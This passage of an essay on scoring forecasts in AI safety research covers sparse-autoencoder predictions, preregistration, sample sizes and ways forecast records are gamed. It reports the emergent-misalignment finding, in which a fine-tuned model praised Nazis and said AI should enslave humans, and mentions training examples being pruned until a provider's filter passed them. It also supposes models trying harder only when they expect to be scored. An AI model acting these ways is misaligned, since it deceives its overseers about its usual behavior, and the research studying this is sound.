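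Casper did very well as a forecaster. His Brier score was 0.022, compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast at the true rate of 30%. If his probabilities had been exactly right, he could have expected a score of about 0.10. Some of the items were easy, though, since few people would have doubted that a paper would show attractive examples.

The paper's shortfall is also smaller than it sounds. If the ten events were independent, the standard deviation of the number that occur is

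$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum p(1-p)} \approx 1.02,$$

so the paper was only about 0.7 standard deviations below expectation. On every item it did what Casper had thought most likely. It scored below zero because the seven unlikely items added up to one expected achievement, and the paper managed none of them. By his own numbers, there was a one-in-three chance of that.

The sign of the score also depends on Casper's decision not to count the sixth prediction as met. A reader asked whether Anthropic's demonstrations of steering the model with features counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they did not meet the prediction because Anthropic had not started from a predetermined set of edits or compared its method with others. But in the list as he later reprinted it, a comparison with other methods is part of the fourth prediction, not the sixth. If he had counted the sixth as met, the paper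 would have scored +0.26 and beaten his expectations, while his Brier score would have worsened to 0.072.

Casper then asked whether Anthropic's interpretability research was partly "safety washing", meaning work promoted as safety research for the sake of image. The score can't support that suspicion, because it covers only the achievements that Casper chose to list. Another reader thought it important that the method worked on a large model at all, an achievement that wasn't on the list.

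In October 2024, Casper made eight more predictions about what the next paper on sparse autoencoders from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would achieve. This time, a result counted only if it was competitive with other methods. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behavior present in the training data, and 10% to 20% to each of the others.

Rohin Shah replied on behalf of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He wrote that if the team got good results on any one of the eight, it would probably publish a paper about that alone, and that its next paper might instead contain basic research or negative results. He therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100%, not 165%. He called "the next paper" a fragile criterion, because it depends on how much work a team decides to put into one publication, and recommended asking what would happen by a certain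 date. Casper answered that an average of 1.65 achievements seemed reasonable to him, but he promised not to complain too much if a paper did one thing really well, even though it would score −0.65 under his rule.

Google DeepMind published negative results on the method in 2025. If they count as its "next paper" and as achieving none of the eight items, the paper scores −1.65, the lowest possible, and the forecasts get a Brier score of 0.066, about two-thirds of which comes from the 60% forecast. Yet a laboratory that publishes a fair test that its method failed gives readers something Casper had found missing from Anthropic's work.

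### Whether sparse autoencoders would beat simpler methods

Casper also commented on a public prediction market set up by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Participants bet on whether sparse autoencoders or a similar method would beat the baselines on a practical task within a year. The question concerned method transfer, since a technique that produces recognizable features may still not help with practical work. The market probability was 63%, which Casper found surprisingly low. He said he would "take the over", meaning he would bet on "yes".

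His statement is hard to score because it fits any probability from 64% to 99%. Across that range, the Brier penalty would be below 0.14 for a "yes" and above 0.39 for a "no". The criterion for a "yes" was also lenient, because one success would be enough even if the method failed on every other task.

In one of their 2025 tests, the Google DeepMind researchers tried to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those in the training data. They compared ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers applied directly to a model's activations, with probes that used only a few autoencoder features. They had hoped that breaking activations cleanly into concepts would help with unfamiliar requests, but the ordinary probes did better.

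Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what this meant. He thought even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe on this task. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't specific to sparse autoencoders. A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a close result would have been acceptable but a clear gap was not. The team had also failed at other practical tasks, and the few successes they knew of seemed contrived.

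Marks made this argument publicly after the results were out. He admitted that he should probably write more publicly about which applications looked promising, because he had been leaving these opinions in document comments and chat messages. If he and the team had each recorded beforehand a probability and what they would conclude from either result, readers could tell how much of the disagreement existed before the experiment.

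An apparent success can also look less impressive once someone tries a simpler method. In 2024, Marks and others used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a small model that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Casper praised this work. Later, deleting gendered words turned out to do well on the same task. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases, although he still thought there were problems that almost no other technique could solve. A resolver deciding whether a method "beat the baselines" can compare it only with the baselines people have tried by then.

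### The survey before the emergent misalignment paper

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a result that few people seem to have foreseen. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class.

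Before publication, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. According to Evans's description in *On Emergent Misalignment*, which collects reactions to the paper, respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility towards humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

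Hiding the real results among plausible alternatives was a good idea, because respondents couldn't infer from a question that something interesting had happened. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. Very specific results are also nearly always surprising. A researcher could have given a 30% chance to bad behavior spreading in some way beyond code and a 1% chance to the model praising Hitler. The ratings of the real results therefore mean little without the ratings of the alternatives.

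When people on social media called the result obvious, Evans could point to the survey. One critic replied that he disagreed with the surveyed researchers. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said that he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. This was correct, but it would have been equally correct if the model had become lazy or rude.

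*Nature* later published the paper as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, along with the referees' reports. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another first described the observations as original, but wrote in the second round of review that the result wasn't surprising, because earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The team replied that this could explain why a model helps people who ask for harmful things, but not why theirs gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Models that had stopped refusing also behaved differently from theirs in tests. If the team is right, the referee had a convincing explanation for a different result, much as Shah's audience had explained the results of a flawed method.

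The team hadn't expected the result either. Betley explains in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that they were studying whether models can describe their own learned behavior. OpenAI's filter had rejected the insecure-code examples, and he kept removing suspicious ones until the file passed. While trying out the trained model, he happened to ask how well it was aligned with human values, and its answer was unexpectedly low. A colleague suggested checking whether the answer was accurate. Only about 5% of the answers to the final version of their test question were misaligned, so a few unlucky samples could have hidden the effect. With 2,000 training examples, the effect would have been very weak. The experiment was unplanned, so nobody could have recorded a forecast for it.

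*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another team, cites the survey as evidence of an "alarming gap" in researchers' understanding of alignment. That seems right for this kind of training. As with the experts in METR's trial, a larger panel would probably have made the same mistake.

The survey is much weaker evidence that alignment researchers forecast badly in general. The team had a special reason to run it, because the result had surprised them. If experts give a 2% chance to each of 100 strange outcomes and two of them occur, the experts are well calibrated, but a survey about either outcome would make them look like bad forecasters. The survey also can't show who has better judgment, because everyone shared the same failure.

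Once researchers knew about the effect, they could study it and try to predict it. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for a "toxic persona", and could strengthen or weaken the misbehavior by adjusting those features. This supports the Google DeepMind researcher's view in the debate with Marks that the method is most useful for discovery, although other teams found ways to control the misbehavior without sparse autoencoders. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) turns the effect into a forecasting task. An AI system reads samples of training data and rates, for example, whether they teach a coherent bad character or reflect a broad disregard for users, rules or truth. Its instructions describe earlier findings about the causes, so the system applies a known pattern to new data, which is easier than foreseeing the pattern.

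### Scoring AI judges against expert opinion

The respondents to Evans's survey judged results that the team had already observed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody carried out the proposals as part of the test, so there were no results to check the models' answers against, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the researchers' opinion.

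Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered the proposals for each question, first alone and then in two pairs, which discussed their disagreements separately. Baig and colleagues then checked each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair.

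At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but it was 68% when a researcher was strongly confident. The final test keeps only 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Agreement on these pairs was 77%.

Baig and colleagues describe the 77% as the estimated accuracy of human experts, but it measures how often researchers agree, and they could agree and be wrong. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for an idea before anyone carried it out were mostly a poor guide to its scores afterward. The test also favors easy cases, because it leaves out most of the judgments on which the researchers were unsure or divided.

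The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because with so few pairs, the best of 19 models choosing at random would reach about 60% nearly half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it had learned something about the researchers' preferences.

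Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it agreed with the researchers on about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they had seen the instructions telling the researchers not to focus on this. So the low score on the 18 pairs partly reflects how well Fable 5 followed the instructions, and it doesn't show that the model preferred research that would have turned out worse.

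Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they disagreed about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. For many of these factual disagreements, each researcher could have recorded a probability and they could have tested their predictions with an experiment. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so they could have correctly predicted the same experimental result and still disagreed about which proposal was better.

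## How many forecasts a record needs and how it can be manipulated

The number of forecasts a record needs depends on how large a difference in skill people want to detect. Suppose a skilled forecaster gives 70% to the more likely answer on every question and is right 70% of the time, while a second forecaster always says 50%. The skilled forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.09 when she is right and 0.49 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.21, while the second forecaster's penalty is always 0.25.

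On any single question, she beats him by 0.16 or loses by 0.24. Her lead averages 0.04 per question with a standard deviation of 0.183, so luck can easily hide her skill on a short list. She finishes behind him whenever she gets fewer than 60% of the questions right. With 20 questions, she finishes behind 11% of the time and ties with him another 11% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing language models that also works for forecasters. People usually ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. This requires

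$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.183^2}{0.04^2}\approx 165 \text{ questions.}$$

Telling two researchers apart is usually harder, because both of them know something. The table shows how many questions the skilled forecaster needs against better-informed rivals:

| Rival's forecast when the true chance is 70% | Her average lead per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 660 |
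| 65% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |

Each time the gap between the two forecasts halves, the number of questions needed quadruples. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a similar case in which every event is 50% likely. Someone whose forecasts are always 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay once won his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting contest, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

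### Questions from the same project

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Five forecasts about one project usually aren't, because they depend on the same data, code and theory. If a project contributes *m* questions, and the score differences within a project have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+4\times 0.2 = 1.8$$

for five questions and a correlation of 0.2. The forecaster then needs about 300 questions, from 60 projects. Asking more about each project helps less and less. With the same correlation, she would need at least 33 projects even if she asked a thousand questions about each.

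The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values can be higher. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test is about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate how confidently it can tell models apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Achieving the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as much independent data.

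A human researcher who finishes five projects a year and records five forecasts on each would need 12 years to collect 300. An AI agent can be much faster. At Kanke's limit of 45 minutes each, 300 experiments would take at most 225 hours of computing, or less than a day on ten processors. People may still have to check the outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), people with AI assistance typically took 6 to 12 minutes to resolve a question about world events, though some questions took 55 minutes. At ten minutes each, 300 questions would take 50 hours.

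An agent's record can also contain less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Each model in Kanke's study made about 70 forecasts, all about the same seven papers. If forecasts on the same paper had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 25 independent forecasts, and more experiments on the same papers could never raise that number above 35. A laboratory that wants a reliable record should therefore spend its money on more papers, with fewer experiments on each.

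The other difficulty with AI is that a developer may replace a model within months, while a human researcher changes slowly over 12 years. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, warns that a model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same. A record therefore applies only to one exact version, working with particular instructions and tools. The old record is only a first guess about the new version, though a reasonable one, since the two probably have a lot in common.

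Reusing the old questions saves time, but the new version may have been trained on the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data officially ended in October 2023. When they told it that its data ended in November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They can't rule out a good guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

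A forecaster can also infer the answers to some old questions from the fact that they have been settled. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 testing a forecaster with a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. At least 10% of the questions in one published test set were trivial for this kind of reason. It is safest to start a new record with forecasts of experiments that nobody has run.

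### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Researchers need far fewer questions if the forecasters they compare all answer the same ones. To compare the skilled forecaster who says 70% with the rival who says 60%, 660 questions are enough if both answer the same ones, but each needs about 3,300 if they answer different ones, even when the questions are all equally hard. When both answer the same question, an unlikely outcome raises both penalties, so much of the bad luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With separate questions, one forecaster may score worse only because more of their questions had unlikely outcomes.

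Adjusting for difficulty doesn't fully solve this. A forecaster who always gives the local frequency of rain scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a town where it rains one day in ten. MacKay points out that dividing scores by these baselines also changes how heavily mistakes are penalized. Being 10 percentage points off adds 0.01 to the score in both towns, which is 4% of the baseline in the first and 11% in the second. He concludes that scores from different sets of events can't be compared fairly.

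When forecasters can't all answer every question, organizers can still compare each answer with other people's answers to the same question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) did this for 398 questions by standardizing the scores on each question before averaging them. This works only if several people answer each question, but most researchers forecast experiments that nobody else forecasts. For AI agents, fresh copies like Kanke's can easily supply the missing forecasts.

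Picking the best of many forecasters takes more data than comparing two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions. A forecaster who was typically 10 points off beat one who was 15 points off 78% of the time. But when 300 contestants competed, with errors from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. A few of the many less accurate contestants outscored them because their errors happened to move their forecasts closer to what occurred.

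The paradox faded when Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, and his simulation assumed that their errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same evidence and share many of their mistakes. Still, a laboratory that tests ten models and keeps the one with the best score should expect some of that model's lead to be luck. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still look different at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software tool for comparing language models, corrects for every pair, not only those the user wants to report. With the simplest correction, which divides the 5% by 45, the first example would need about 350 questions instead of 165.

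### Ways to improve a record without improving the forecasts

A long record on shared questions protects against luck, but a forecaster can still make it look better than it should. Some of the methods below are dishonest, and others are habits that people may not notice in themselves.

| What the forecaster does | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Chooses easy questions, or easy thresholds | Someone else sets the questions, and other forecasters answer them too |
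| Registers a vague event | Before the experiment, two people resolve a few invented results and reword the event if they disagree |
| Records many predictions and shows a few | A registry numbers every prediction and publishes all of them by a fixed date |
| Runs pilot experiments first | The forecaster discloses every pilot, and rivals see the results before they forecast |
| Changes the rules | A named person compares the final report with the dated original |
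| Influences the outcome | Someone who hasn't seen the forecast runs the experiment, and a third person resolves it |
| Exaggerates in order to come first | Rewards depend on the score itself, and everyone forecasts before the first result |
| Takes care only when expecting to be scored | All forecasts use the same form, and a random draw later decides which ones count |

A forecast of a vaguely defined event can be scored in more ways than people expect. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts how often people will share a social-media post. The model is right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will be shared at least ten times, because very few posts are shared that often. When the task is to predict the number of shares, it explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had forecast that the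 model would "predict sharing well" could honestly believe that either result showed whether the forecast was correct.

Publishing only the best predictions can produce an impressive record without any skill. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If he answers 20 such sets and publishes only the best, he has a two-in-three chance of showing a record that good. Date stamps alone don't prevent this. Hofman and colleagues note that the main registration sites let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it. A date stamp therefore shows when the published set was made, but not whether the forecaster made 19 others and kept them private.

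Forecasters can influence outcomes without intending to cheat. A researcher who gives her own method a 90% chance of beating the baseline may tune the method for a week and the baseline for an afternoon. Hofman and colleagues list this uneven effort among common reasons for inflated results in machine learning. Blinding the experimenter and fixing the hours or computing time for each method in advance both help.

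Forecasters can have an incentive to exaggerate even though the Brier score is proper, because a proper score rewards honesty only on average. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who considers the next US presidential election a toss-up and has to answer many questions that depend on it. If 20 questions depend on it completely, honest answers of 50% score exactly 0.25. If the forecaster instead picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had already won, the expected score is much worse, at 0.5, but there is a 50% chance of a perfect 0.

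The second strategy makes sense for anyone who benefits only from finishing first. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports a simulated contest with ten questions in which skilled forecasters who pushed their probabilities towards 0 or 1 did better than those who answered honestly. A laboratory creates the same incentive if it uses only the top-scoring model.

### A trial of preregistration in machine learning

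Hofman and colleagues tried some of these safeguards on a small scale, using a two-part form for researchers who build predictive models. Researchers complete the first part before training any models, stating the outcome they will predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They complete the second part after choosing a final model but before running it on the test data, which is reserved for a single final check. In this part, they describe the model, report any changes to the first part and state whether they have already looked at the test data.

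Six doctoral students used the form in 90-minute sessions. Their task was to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. It had 12 possible outcome questions, such as whether life often seems meaningless, and 24 questions about behavior. Several students wanted to leave their options open, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to particular variables or data transformations. During training, one student came to think the registered method for filling in missing answers was poor, but kept to the plan.

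The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test result was worse than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing it again. The final score would then be too high unless the researcher reported every attempt. Two of the students also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration as they worked.

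This was after an explanation of the form's purpose, so filling in a form evidently doesn't ensure that people understand it. The trial can't show how much the form improves research, because it had six participants and no comparison group, and the students described what they would do in an imagined situation. It does show that competent people can break the rules without noticing. One student proposed having software log each step with a time stamp. Jessica Hullman, who helped run the trial, wrote in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that the procedure is "still an honor system".

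### Locking down experiments with AI agents

Experiments on AI systems offer even more ways to get a desired result, because an extra attempt costs, in Vaccaro's words, "seconds and pennies". Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment.

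The results ranged from negative values, where the models moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. The typical human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could choose three models and a suitable prompt and report consistent human-like anchoring, or choose others and report none. The demonstration shows that researchers could do this without readers knowing, not that they often do. A forecast that "language models will show anchoring" has the same problem, because whoever designs the experiment can largely decide whether it comes true.

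Vaccaro's template requires researchers to register the following before they collect data:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, and the limits on computing and retries
- every prompt, word for word
- the rules for refusals and unusable answers
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis
- a statement that data collection has not begun

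Researchers may adapt the design if they set the rule in advance. For example, they can register a plan to switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. They can also register several versions of the design if they report all of them.

Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need it more, because nothing else discourages people from trying versions until one works. This seems right for forecasts too. Anyone can secretly run a cheap experiment before forecasting its result, and a forecast made after a pilot mostly tests whether the result will repeat. Vaccaro admits that disclosure depends on honesty. When money or reputation is at stake, it is safer to have another team choose the final data or prompts after the forecasts are in. The template is still a proposal,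 and no trial has yet tested whether it changes what researchers report.

### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

The *Nature Human Behaviour* paper that credited preregistration and similar practices with making findings replicable shows how preregistration can fail as a safeguard. It reported that 86% of replications of 16 newly discovered effects succeeded and stated, with a link, that all the analyses were preregistered. Nosek, the best-known advocate of preregistration, was one of its authors.

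In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), Hullman describes following the link and finding two plans, from 2018 and 2019, neither of which contained the paper's main analysis. According to *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, the project had been designed to study the "decline effect", in which findings supposedly fade as scientists keep investigating them. The researchers found no support for that hypothesis, moved it to the supplement, and focused the paper on replicability instead.

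The researchers' measure of replicability wasn't in the plans either. They counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the first study, and they included laboratories' replications of their own findings. These choices may have been reasonable, but nobody can tell whether the researchers made them before or after seeing the data. In forecasting terms, they replaced the registered event with a different one and reported it as the original.

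The journal retracted the paper in 2024, after an investigation that lasted more than seven months. Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, wrote in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that two of the original referees had complained about missing information on the pilot studies. The paper reported that those pilots were preregistered too, but when she looked for the preregistrations, she found only a handful. In the discussion below her article, Gelman said that many published papers have similar faults and are never retracted.

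The dated plans were public throughout, and comparing them with the paper would have exposed the problem before publication. But nobody in particular seems to be responsible for checking. Imai and colleagues surveyed experimental economists, 70% of whom said they look at preregistration documents at least some of the time when reviewing a paper. The respondents disagreed about who is responsible for doing so. Most would let researchers depart from a plan as much as they like if they explain why. That is sensible for an analysis plan, but a forecast can't be changed this way. If the event changes, the resolver should void the old question, keep it visible in the record, and ask for new forecasts.

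### Forecasts made with more care than usual

A researcher can follow every rule and still produce a record that misrepresents how she normally works. If she spends an hour on each forecast she expects others to score, but ten seconds on the judgments that guide her project from day to day, her record covers a kind of judgment she rarely makes.

AI systems could show the same gap if a model can tell from its instructions that a forecast will be scored, and works harder on it or answers more cautiously. Drawing the scored forecasts at random from everything the system has predicted reduces the problem, because the system can't tell in advance which ones will count. With AI, a laboratory can also test for the gap directly by giving the same questions to two copies of a model, telling one that its answers will be scored and placing the questions in the middle of routine work for the other. Because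 both copies answer the same questions, the comparison needs relatively few of them. If the copy that was told about the scoring is clearly more accurate, that would mean the scored record overstates the model's usual accuracy. If there is no difference, the model may be equally careful whether or not it is scored, or it may have recognized the routine work as a test.

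## Judgments that no near outcome will settle

A record of forecasts about next month's experiments helps with judgments about the next decade only if short-range accuracy carries over to long range. Testing this properly takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most people who argue about it just list a few old forecasts that now look wise or foolish.

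### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine in the second were specialists in border disputes. The table gives their Brier scores:

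| Questions | Constant forecast at the true rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 10 and 25 years, everyone beat the constant forecast, even though it had the benefit of hindsight. Scores get worse with time partly because change is rarer over five years, which makes "no change" an easy answer. Compared with the constant forecast, the border forecasts were about a third better at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth better at 25. The nuclear experts were still about 50% better at 25 years.

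The nuclear experts led at five years and still led at 25, which is some evidence that an early lead lasts. But this compares two groups and doesn't measure whether the same individuals stayed accurate. The short and long questions also concerned the same countries, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Anyone who had worried about those three would have scored well over nearly any forecast period. Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant lead for the experts, but their test overstates the evidence because it treats 126 combinations of country, year and period as independent. They also concede that their results come from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

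The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. The nuclear experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others gave 13%, so the experts scored better when no war came. Over 100 years, their estimates were 40% and 42%, so trusting the better forecasters would hardly change the estimate. It would also hardly change the long-term risk estimates in the 2022 tournament. Neither study measures how a person's accuracy now correlates with their accuracy decades later, which is what a laboratory would want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to compare short-range with medium-range accuracy after its next questions resolve in 2030.

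Some of the outcomes were open to dispute, so Tetlock and colleagues scored those cases both ways. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't openly become a nuclear power until its tests in 1998. Treating it as a declared power from the start didn't change the five-year scores of either experts or non-experts. Treating the border between China and India as changed raised the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17, about equally for both groups. Ambiguity about an outcome doesn't matter much for comparing forecasters if their order stays the same under every reasonable reading, but the order of the two readers who forecast Turner's maze results reversed depending on the reading.

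It is also possible to check a long-range forecast for consistency right away. If the risk of an event is constant and someone gives it a 10% chance in the next five years, she should give it

$$1-(1-0.10)^5 \approx 41\%$$

over 25 years. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more gave later figures below what this formula implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. A forecaster who departs from the formula may have a good reason to expect the risk to fall, but she should be able to say what it is.

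### Near-term signs of a distant outcome

Researchers can look for events that will happen soon and bear on a judgment about the distant future. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a version in which analysts imagine several futures and write clusters of questions whose answers will show early which one is emerging.

Suppose a team gives a 40% chance to the claim that its lie detector will still work on far more capable models. The near-term sign is whether the detector works, unchanged, on next year's model. The team expects this with 80% probability if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

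$$P(\text{claim}\mid\text{works next year})=\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.3}=64\%$$

$$P(\text{claim}\mid\text{fails next year})=\frac{0.4\times0.2}{0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.7}=16\%$$

The team's belief will move by 24 percentage points whatever happens. In general, the average movement is

$$2\times\text{prior}\times(1-\text{prior})\times\text{difference between the two probabilities},$$

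where the prior is the team's initial belief, here 0.4. If the team had expected the sign with 90% probability under the claim and 85% otherwise, the average movement would be only 2.4 points. A laboratory that scores forecasts of both signs could therefore give the first one ten times the weight.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for nearer-term questions that would help forecast whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. According to Metaculus, which later put the questions to the public, the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters, and identified four events as the most informative. That ranking rests on the forecasters' own estimates, since nobody can yet compare the events with the final outcome. Informative questions can also be scarce. In the 2023 project with skeptics and worried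 experts, the best question would have narrowed their disagreement by only about 5%.

The method's main weakness is that the outcome tests the forecast of the sign but not the sign's link to the distant claim. The team in the example gives the detector a 50% chance of working next year. Suppose a rival team has the same prior but gives the detector a 55% chance if the claim is true and a 45% chance if it is false. Its overall forecast is 49%, so the two teams will get almost the same Brier score. But the rival considers the sign weak evidence about the claim, so its belief will move by only about 5 points. One of the teams is wrong about how strongly the sign bears on the claim, and the Brier score can't show which.

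Past cases can sometimes help when the outcome is far off. If ten earlier detectors still worked after one new generation of models, researchers can count how many still worked after three more. Where there are no such cases, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest testing how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgments of how informative a question is, which uses other people's opinions in place of the missing outcome.

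### Testing a random sample

Many judgments go unscored only because testing them would cost too much. A laboratory can record all its judgments, including its decisions to drop an idea, and draw lots to decide which ones get an expensive test. If the draw is fair, the tested judgments represent the rest.

Researcher A, in the earlier invented example, was right on 85% of the 600 judgments that an outcome settled but on only 55% of the other 400. Suppose those 400 can be tested at some expense, and the laboratory tests 40 of them, chosen at random. It should find that A was right on about 22, with a 95% interval for the accuracy of roughly 40% to 70%. That would be enough to show that A's 85% accuracy doesn't extend to the other judgments, but not that researcher B is better overall. B's true lead is only 3.8 points, and testing 40 judgments from each researcher would estimate that lead with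 a standard error of about 4 points.

The judgments don't all need the same chance of being tested. If the laboratory selects each cheap test with probability one half and each expensive test with probability one tenth, it can count each cheap result twice and each expensive result ten times. The average is then right in expectation, but one wrong judgment on an expensive test can dominate it.

Laboratories normally test the ideas they like, which can undermine the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose a laboratory runs only the experiments with forecasts above 50%. A researcher who believes her idea has a 55% chance expects a Brier penalty of about 0.25 if she says so. If she says 45%, the laboratory doesn't run the experiment and she receives no penalty. The laboratory can fix this by giving every idea a known chance of being tested and weighting the results as above, because a penalty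 applied a tenth of the time but counted ten times has the same expected size as one that always applies. Kanke avoided the problem by running every proposal regardless of its rank.

Tetlock and colleagues call random sampling the textbook solution to biased questions, but point out that nobody knows how to define the full set of questions that bear on a large debate. They suggest instead that each side nominate hard but fair questions for the other, in the hope that the two biases offset each other. A laboratory can sample more easily because it can draw from a log of its own decisions. But it can't test a model that doesn't exist, so the sample never represents judgments about such models.

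### Predicting another skilled group's answer

If forecasts can't be tested against an outcome, an organizer can still compare forecasters with each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with good records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best guess at their answer should be her best guess at the truth.

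Karger and colleagues give an example of how rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can go wrong. Three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and the prize is the same in each case. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and that anyone who works hard will reach the same number, then only agreement on 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs participants who are known to be diligent.

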